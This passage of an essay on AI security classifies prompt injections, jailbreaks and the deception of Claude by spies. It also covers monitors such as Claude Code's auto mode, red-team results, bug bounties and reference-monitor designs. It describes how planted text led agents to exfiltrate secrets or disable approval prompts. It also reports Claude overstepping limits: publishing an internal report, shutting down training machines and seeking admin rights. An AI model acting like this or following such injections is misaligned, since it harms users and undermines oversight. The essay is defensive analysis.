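2. A jailbreak overrides those rules.
3. Anyone who overrides part of a system without authority breaks its integrity.

A vendor's technical rules are part of the system, and they are the rules NIST has in mind. Azure's filters are software that runs on every request, and Claude's tendency to refuse is in its weights, so both are as much a part of the product as a password check. Microsoft's written code of conduct is separate from the product, so a customer who violates it breaks an agreement without interfering with the product itself.

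It is harder to say that a jailbreak overrides the rules. The spies gave Claude a false account of the facts, and its rule against attacking other people's networks would have permitted the work if that account had been true. They didn't change the rule or persuade Claude to set it aside, and the rule would still have applied to the next customer who asked for help with a break-in.

In the GitHub Copilot exploit, planted text changed a stored setting so that Copilot stopped asking for approval. That attack fully overrode a safeguard, as does retraining a model to remove its refusals, an attack that NIST also lists. Most jailbreaks only evade the safeguard, so "override" is accurate only if it includes getting a forbidden result while the rule remains in force. That seems to me a fair but weaker use of the word. Moia and colleagues also write that a jailbreak makes the model's behaviour unpredictable.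 The espionage case doesn't support this, because the group relied on Claude for long, complicated operations, even if it had to check the results.

The last premise holds only if integrity covers a model's actions as well as stored information, since a jailbreak can leave stored information unaltered. Under that broader definition, the argument succeeds because the spies got Claude to take actions they had no authority to direct. Anthropic has authority over what Claude may do, and users have only the authority Anthropic grants them.

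The counterfactual test gave the opposite result because it took the user's request as the standard. That was reasonable for planted emails, where the user is the victim, but it ignores the other parties entitled to set limits on the answer. For example, a customer might talk a shop's chatbot into promising a refund that the shop's instructions forbid. The customer asked for that answer, but most people would say the customer had tampered with the chatbot. A better test would compare the answer with what the same request would have produced if the user had told the truth and the model had followed the developer's and vendor's rules. Jailbreaks and the deception of Claude both fail that test.

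So the argument works if integrity covers actions and the vendor's technical rules count. Neither case then disproves the claim that the three properties cover all attacks, though that claim may not extend beyond attacks.

### A heading that covers almost everything

Widening integrity like this makes the label fit nearly every attack, so an analyst learns hardly anything from it. The broader definitions already covered every successful prompt injection. If going against the vendor's wishes is enough, even the flaw in ChatGPT's crawler becomes an integrity attack, and only cases such as silent eavesdropping or a plain flood of traffic fall outside.

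Existing classifications show the problem. Moia and colleagues list 52 threats and label each by its main type of damage: 28 integrity, 17 confidentiality and seven availability. All 28 integrity threats have the same stated goal, "LLM Misuse". They include poisoned training data, a worm-like infection that passes between agents, and a user who gets forbidden answers by pretending. The 2026 survey marks eight of its eleven attack families under integrity.

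A broad class is still useful if it has good subdivisions. Moia and colleagues divide theirs by method, with 18 of the 28 threats under malicious prompting. That puts the agent infection and the pretending user in the same group, although one has an unsuspecting victim at the keyboard and the other has the attacker there. Dividing the class by whose authority the attacker overrode would separate them:

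| Whose authority | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's | A calendar invitation makes Gemini open the windows |
| The developer's | A customer makes a shop's chatbot promise a forbidden refund (invented) |
| The vendor's | Spies deceive Claude into attacking networks |
| Another customer's | Strangers spend an Azure customer's balance |

The 2026 survey recommends something similar for agents, but as a protection rather than a way to classify attacks. It argues that a system should record which person or organisation authorised each action and which untrusted text influenced it. An analyst could often read the subdivision directly from that record. The espionage campaign would be harder to classify, because the record would show an account holder authorising every step, and the analyst would still have to discover that the account holder was lying.

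Authorization also varies between customers. Microsoft lets some approved customers change Azure's content filters, so generating the same picture could be misuse on one account and permitted on another. This doesn't undermine the classification, since whether reading a file is a breach also depends on which employee reads it.

When integrity is divided this way, it includes NIST's fourth category, attacks in which a user overrides the vendor's technical rules, as a subclass. NIST then disagrees with Moia and colleagues mostly about where to classify these attacks. The classification still matters because a reader who sees a count of 28 integrity threats may think there are 28 ways to deceive an innocent user. It also affects the choice of remedy. Asking the user to confirm an action can stop a planted instruction, but a user who is attacking the vendor will approve the action.

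Subdividing attacks by whose authority they override doesn't distinguish a planted instruction that steals data from one that falsifies an answer, since both override the user's authority. An analyst therefore still needs to label every property an attack breaks.

Widening integrity to cover the attack on Microsoft's filters still leaves out the harm to the celebrities in the pictures. They were not users, customers or developers of Azure, so they had no authority over it that an attacker could override. The harm to them needs a heading such as safety, which concerns harm rather than who controls the system.

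## Where the defences are concentrated

Most of the documented exploits steal data, and many of the fixes that vendors have announced closed a route by which the data got out. It is tempting to conclude that the four vendors concentrate their defences on confidentiality and leave integrity and availability exposed. That conclusion needs three further premises:

1. The published reports are a fair sample of the attacks.
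2. An attack keeps its label when the sorting rule changes.
3. A fix protects only the property named in the label.

All three are doubtful. The conclusion is still partly right, because vendors have better tools against theft than against false answers, but counting reports and fixes cannot establish it.

### Reports, fixes and labels

Scans of the open web have found few injections designed to steal data and many designed to disrupt the AI systems reading the page. Google (2026) describes a website with planted text meant to lure AI systems to a page that streams text forever, which could waste their resources or make them time out. Among published exploits, many steal data and few attack availability. The web scans are no more representative than the published exploits, since they miss attacks sent by email. The two sources differ so much that neither can be used to describe attacks in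 general.

The number of fixes adds little independent evidence, because vendors usually announce a fix in response to a report. If researchers mainly report thefts, vendors will mainly announce fixes for thefts, even if they had already put as much work into protecting integrity and availability. For example, outsiders know that ChatGPT stops a tool loop after ten calls only because Rehberger tried to start one.

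The classification also depends on the sorting rule. Most of the thefts become integrity attacks if they are sorted by the first property broken. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, instead classifies eleven real attacks by the security principles they violated. All eleven violated "secure information flow", the principle that sensitive information should not reach untrusted places. This looks like strong evidence that confidentiality is the main problem.

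But one of the eleven let an attacker run arbitrary commands through a programming agent called Amp, which could do far more damage than a leak. Six of the eleven also violated "least privilege", the principle that a component should have only the permissions its task requires. The paper's discussion lists least privilege among the principles violated by SpAIware, the attack through ChatGPT's memory, but its summary table leaves that box empty. The sample isn't independent of Rehberger's catalogue, since both include SpAIware and the paper lists Embrace The Red among its authors' affiliations.

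### Where the recorded fixes act

The third premise is the weakest. The property a fix protects depends on where the fix acts, and only one group of fixes mainly protects confidentiality.

| Where the fix acts | Recorded examples | What it can protect |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Microsoft's injection classifier; options to keep outside mail away from Copilot | All three properties |
| What the model may do | Confirmation before a ChatGPT plugin sends email; Google's confirmations for sensitive actions | Integrity, and any other property that the blocked action would have harmed |
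| What may leave | Checks on image and link addresses; random padding of encrypted traffic | Mainly confidentiality |
| How much the model may consume | ChatGPT's limit of ten calls in a loop | Availability and the operator's money |

Most of the documented defences restrict what data may leave the system, and, as predicted in the conclusion, they do less to protect integrity. After OpenAI closed the image channel that SpAIware used, a web page could still plant a false memory. These controls do give integrity some protection. A filter that removes outside links from an answer also removes links to phishing sites, although it would not have removed the phone number in the Google Docs scam.

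Controls on actions are harder to assign to one property. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's plugins with AI Actions. According to Rehberger, the creator of an action can mark it as consequential, so that ChatGPT asks the user before carrying it out. This confirmation step would help against an unwanted email, whether it contains stolen data or a false statement in the user's name. The control depends on outside developers recognising which of their actions are consequential.

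A flaw in Claude Code also shows the overlap, because a mistake in a list of permitted actions made a loss of confidentiality possible. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but Anthropic had wrongly exempted one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that an instruction hidden in a code file could make Claude Code use that command to send out secrets such as API keys.

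Anthropic now runs an automatic check, called auto mode, on each of Claude Code's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the check stopped inside the company. In one case, Claude tried to put an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. In another, it was about to shut down machines running training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, it tried to get full administrative rights when the task needed only permission to read billing data. No attacker was involved, but the same check stopped threats to confidentiality, availability and integrity, respectively.

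### Warnings in place of fixes

Integrity looks neglected in one respect. In a December 2024 paper, Rehberger wrote that the one mitigation all vendors seemed to have agreed on was a notice that the output is untrustworthy and AI makes mistakes. In the same paper, he recommended measures that software enforces for confidentiality and availability, such as blocking images from unknown servers or limiting how long a request may run.

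Such a notice is true, but it appears under every answer, so it cannot help a user pick out the one that an attacker has changed. It also prepares users for accidental errors rather than tampering. They may check a surprising date or a strange name, but an attacker can make a false bank account number look ordinary.

Rehberger recommends some stronger measures, including citations, and suggests research into marking passages that an assistant copies verbatim from a source. Citations give the user something to check, but the EchoLeak email got Copilot to omit the source that would have revealed the attack. A citation is therefore more reliable if ordinary software adds it without using the model.

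Measures that rely on people's attention have a poor record. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

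The testers had nothing at stake in the test environment, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making a case for its product, but the decline over a session is still believable. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those are presumably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently do read questions that matter. A permanent disclaimer is likely to be less effective than a permission request because it doesn't require a decision or point to anything specific.

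Vendors have added other protections since 2024, such as the confirmations and classifiers that Google announced in 2025. Confirmations protect actions, but they don't help someone who only asked for a summary. A classifier protects the summary if it catches the planted text, but if it misses, the user may have only the disclaimer.

### What the bounty rules reward

Bug bounties, which vendors pay to outsiders who report flaws, show priorities more directly than a count of fixes does. Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, with eight classes of flaw. It pays most for flaws in its flagship products, which include Search, Gemini and the main office applications. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the top two amounts, and Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* gives the others.

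| Class of flaw | Nearest property | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Rogue actions" that change a victim's account or data | Integrity | $20,000 |
| Theft of sensitive data | Confidentiality | $15,000 |
| Lasting manipulation of the assistant's context | Integrity | $5,000 |
| Enabling phishing | Integrity | $5,000 |
| Theft of a model | Confidentiality | $5,000 |
| Bypassing access controls | Depends on what the attacker reaches | Less than $5,000 |
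| Unauthorised use of a product | Disputed | Less than $5,000 |
| Denial of service to other users | Availability | Less than $5,000 |

A bonus for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000. Google's highest reward in the table is for an integrity attack, which contradicts the idea that vendors care mainly about confidentiality. The top class covers attacks that alter the victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", in the wording quoted by TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The low rewards for denial of service fit the small number of availability reports.

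Google also pays different rewards for two kinds of integrity flaw. Those that cause unwanted actions earn the most, while those that plant memories or produce misleading content earn a quarter as much. According to SecurityWeek, the phishing class covers only web code that persists on a Google-branded site, affects other users and appears without a "user-generated content" warning, so a single false summary would probably earn nothing. Adding that warning can also take a flaw out of the programme, even if many readers would ignore the warning.

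Google does not pay for reports of prompt injections, jailbreaks or alignment problems, which it calls "content-related issues" and asks people to report through the products instead. Excluding prompt injection seems inconsistent with one of Google's own examples of a qualifying attack, in which an indirect injection unlocks a smart lock. Presumably Google excludes injections that only produce odd text and pays for those that cause harm. If so, the researcher has to show a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which is hardest when the loss is a false answer.

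Microsoft's treatment was more equal at first. Microsoft (2023) added three AI categories to its severity ratings. The first, "inference manipulation", covers attacks that change a model's response to a single request without changing the model. It is an integrity category that includes false answers. Microsoft's Bing bounty that year paid as much for inference manipulation as for information disclosure or manipulation of the model itself, up to $15,000 for a critical flaw, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*. The bounty paid nothing for moderate flaws of any of the three kinds.

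Microsoft later expanded its Copilot bounty from three types of flaw to fourteen. Most of the additions are familiar software flaws such as command injection. Rewards range from $250 to $30,000, and Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* lists code injection and model manipulation among the flaws that earn the most. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft also began paying up to $5,000 for moderate flaws. That change should help integrity and availability more than confidentiality if falsified or refused answers tend to be rated less severe than stolen email.

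Two of the bounty exclusions for Microsoft 365 Copilot affect what researchers report. Microsoft does not normally pay for prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, which rules out most jailbreaks. Google's exclusions have the same effect, so both companies' bounties discourage research into attacks in which users override the vendor's rules. Microsoft also does not normally pay for kinds of vulnerability it is already investigating broad ways to mitigate. This is reasonable for Microsoft, which would otherwise pay repeatedly for reports of the same weakness. But a researcher who finds a new example of a familiar weakness may decide not to write it up, and the weakness will then look rarer than it is.

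The evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic is less direct. OpenAI treated planted memories as a safety issue and the theft that used them as a security issue, which put confidentiality first in that case. Anthropic graded harmful actions in Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10. Its example of a 10 is leaking a company's entire source code, while deleting rows from a live database is a 7 and overwriting a scratch file is a 0. The scale measures how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it, without reference to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Leaks reasonably rank high on such a scale, because a company can often restore deleted rows from a backup but cannot take back code that a competitor has seen.

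### Training and classifiers

Other defences act before confidentiality, integrity or availability is lost, so a count of fixes under those three headings leaves them out. Damianakis and Psounis group these defences by method. In one group, the model is trained to give some instructions priority over others, as in OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy. A related method, SecAlign, uses preference training, which teaches the model to favour one answer over another. If such training works on the office worker's email, the model ignores the hidden text, whether its aim is a theft, a false bank account or a refusal.

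This kind of training doesn't always work. Damianakis and Psounis cite attackers that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find injections that defeat it. Microsoft's Spotlighting instead marks outside text in the prompt to separate it from instructions, although experiments by Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt how far models rely on such markings.

Other defences are classifiers, some of which scan the incoming text while others monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it has been diverted from its task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that persistent attackers will always evade defences that depend on a model's judgement, and notes that attackers repeatedly did so with earlier image-recognition systems. The paper acknowledges that this prediction is a conjecture, but EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past Microsoft's injection defences.

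Anthropic's auto mode uses two checks. The first scans web pages, files and tool results for attempts to hijack Claude. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to Claude's context instead of warning the user. The second compares each action with what the user wanted and blocks those that look dangerous. Claude can then try a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. An attacker who could trigger enough blocks might stall an unattended agent, which would reduce availability.

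One of auto mode's rules does favour confidentiality. The second check should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. Users who want to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the second check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check against the attacks that succeeded, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Of these, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%, which is still too high for the check to be the only protection.

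### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's rival agent Codex. Trajectory Labs tested the latest public versions as of July 17, 2026, using 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that it did not share with Anthropic, and ran each scenario ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked secrets, financial fraud or stolen login details, so the test covered both confidentiality and integrity.

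| Model | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | None beyond the model | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None beyond the model | 19.03% |

Anthropic writes that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models. The percentages imply 720 attempts on each model, because GPT-5.6 Sol's two rates correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720, and an average of 0.09% over three models corresponds to two successes in 2,160.

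Only two of the 2,160 attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the drop to zero with it shows very little about how much auto mode adds. Nearly all of the resistance was already in the models, presumably from training. OpenAI's automatic review had a much larger measurable benefit, cutting successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds, but the protected model still did worse than the unprotected Claude models.

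Ten runs of one scenario are also not ten different attacks. Suppose that 4% of all scenarios of this kind would work against Claude. The chance that a sample of 72 contained none of them would be:

0.96⁷² ≈ 0.05

If the true rate were just below 4%, the test would still give a clean result about one time in twenty, so it cannot comfortably rule out such a rate. That rate would be enough for an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of companies.

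The most important limit is that Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then tried them unchanged on the newer ones. This was fair to OpenAI, since attacks tuned on one Claude model should transfer at least as well to other Claude models as to OpenAI's. But a real attacker can practise on the current product until something works. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the results.

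Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted more independent confirmation about prompt injection. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, had written that Anthropic should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta", after Willison's name for the three conditions that make data theft possible. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions led the agent to install a second, malicious package.

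Less than three weeks later, Rehberger published the attack on Claude Code that used a harmless-looking program and a planted file. The reported success rate of up to 80% comes from very small samples. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and that two forms of another version succeeded in three of five and four of five. Willison adds that in a few runs, auto mode prevented the agent from stopping the harmful code.

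AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack, which hid prompt injections throughout the source code of a software library. It let an attacker run programs on the computer of someone who had asked Claude Code or Codex to check the library for security problems. It worked in Claude Code's auto mode with several Claude models, including Sonnet 5, one of the three with a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test, and in Codex's automatic review with GPT-5.5. These results are consistent with the test because Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, while Rehberger and AI Now looked for one that worked, as an attacker would.

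The test also doesn't show how well other vendors' products resist attack. Claude's very good result came in July, the same month as the three serious ReLeak thefts from Copilot, which Cato reported to Microsoft within weeks of the test. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying, a year after EchoLeak, that "too little progress has been made". The two results don't show that Claude is safer than Copilot, because an assistant that answers questions about email is a different target from a programming agent, and Cato could adjust its attacks to the live product.

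### Restricting the flow of data

Some designs aim to keep the system safe even after an injection has altered the model's behaviour. Damianakis and Psounis cite one such design, CaMeL, which restricts which steps an agent takes (its control flow) and where information can go (its data flow), however the model behaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for this general approach and compares the model to an untrusted program running on an operating system. The model may request any action, but separate software, called a reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy before the action is carried out.

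In the example of the office worker's inbox, the software could label the worker's emails as private and the stranger's address as an outside destination, and prohibit sending private data to outside destinations. If the hidden text led the model to try to send the inbox to the stranger, the monitor would reject the request. The monitor doesn't have to detect the injection or the reason for the request, so clever wording in the email makes no difference.

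The same monitor would let the false bank details through, because they go from an email to a summary that the worker requested, and the policy allows text from emails to go there. A false notice that Copilot cannot summarise today's mail would pass for the same reason. More generally, Damianakis and Psounis point out that the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only attacks on control and data flow, and do not stop the model from confusing instructions with data.

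A vendor can specify where private data may go and which actions need permission, and ordinary software can enforce those rules. Nobody can write a comparable rule for whether a summary is faithful, because checking it requires understanding the text, which is the job the vendor gave the model. Vendors can therefore firmly protect confidentiality and the integrity of actions, but the integrity of answers depends on training, classifiers and the reader's judgement. Google's bounty also separates actions from answers. This difference in what rules can enforce is a better argument for the original conclusion than any count of fixes.

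Firm protection is also harder to build than the example suggests. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the software may not be able to tell which parts of an answer came from private data. Applying the strictest label to the whole answer would be safe but would block much useful work. The policy has to change with the task, too. If the worker asks the assistant to send a summary to an outside accountant, the rule against outside destinations needs an exception for that address and that information only. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it an unsolved research problem to turn such requests into rules that software can enforce.

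The separate software can also have flaws, as ReLeak's escape from Microsoft's sandbox showed. Engineers can find and repair such flaws one at a time, which nobody has managed with the model's underlying confusion. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI now shares the National Cyber Security Centre's view that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

### What vendors spend

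Published defences may not match what vendors spend on defence. Google is unusually open about its bounties, but even it reveals little about this spending. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that it paid outside researchers over $17 million in 2025 across all its products. Of this, $350,000 was paid through the new AI programme and $3.7 million was for the Chrome browser, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026). However, the AI programme only began in October, and Google had already paid over $400,000 for more than 70 reports on AI at an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April.

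Neither figure is broken down by theft, unwanted actions and denial of service. Even if Google published that breakdown, it would cover only what outsiders had found and reported, not the salaries of the people who train Gemini to resist injections or the computing power for running a classifier on every incoming email. Those costs could easily exceed the bounties, and most of that work would protect all three properties at once.

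A vendor may also fund work that its bounty rules exclude. Google does not pay bounties for jailbreaks, but *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes a plan to give selected researchers grants to study them. Protection against floods of traffic is probably the largest gap in the public record, since vendors have good reason to fund it but little reason to describe it. If the record shows many repaired leaks and few repaired outages, the vendor may be neglecting availability, or it may have dealt with most of the problem before there were failures to report.
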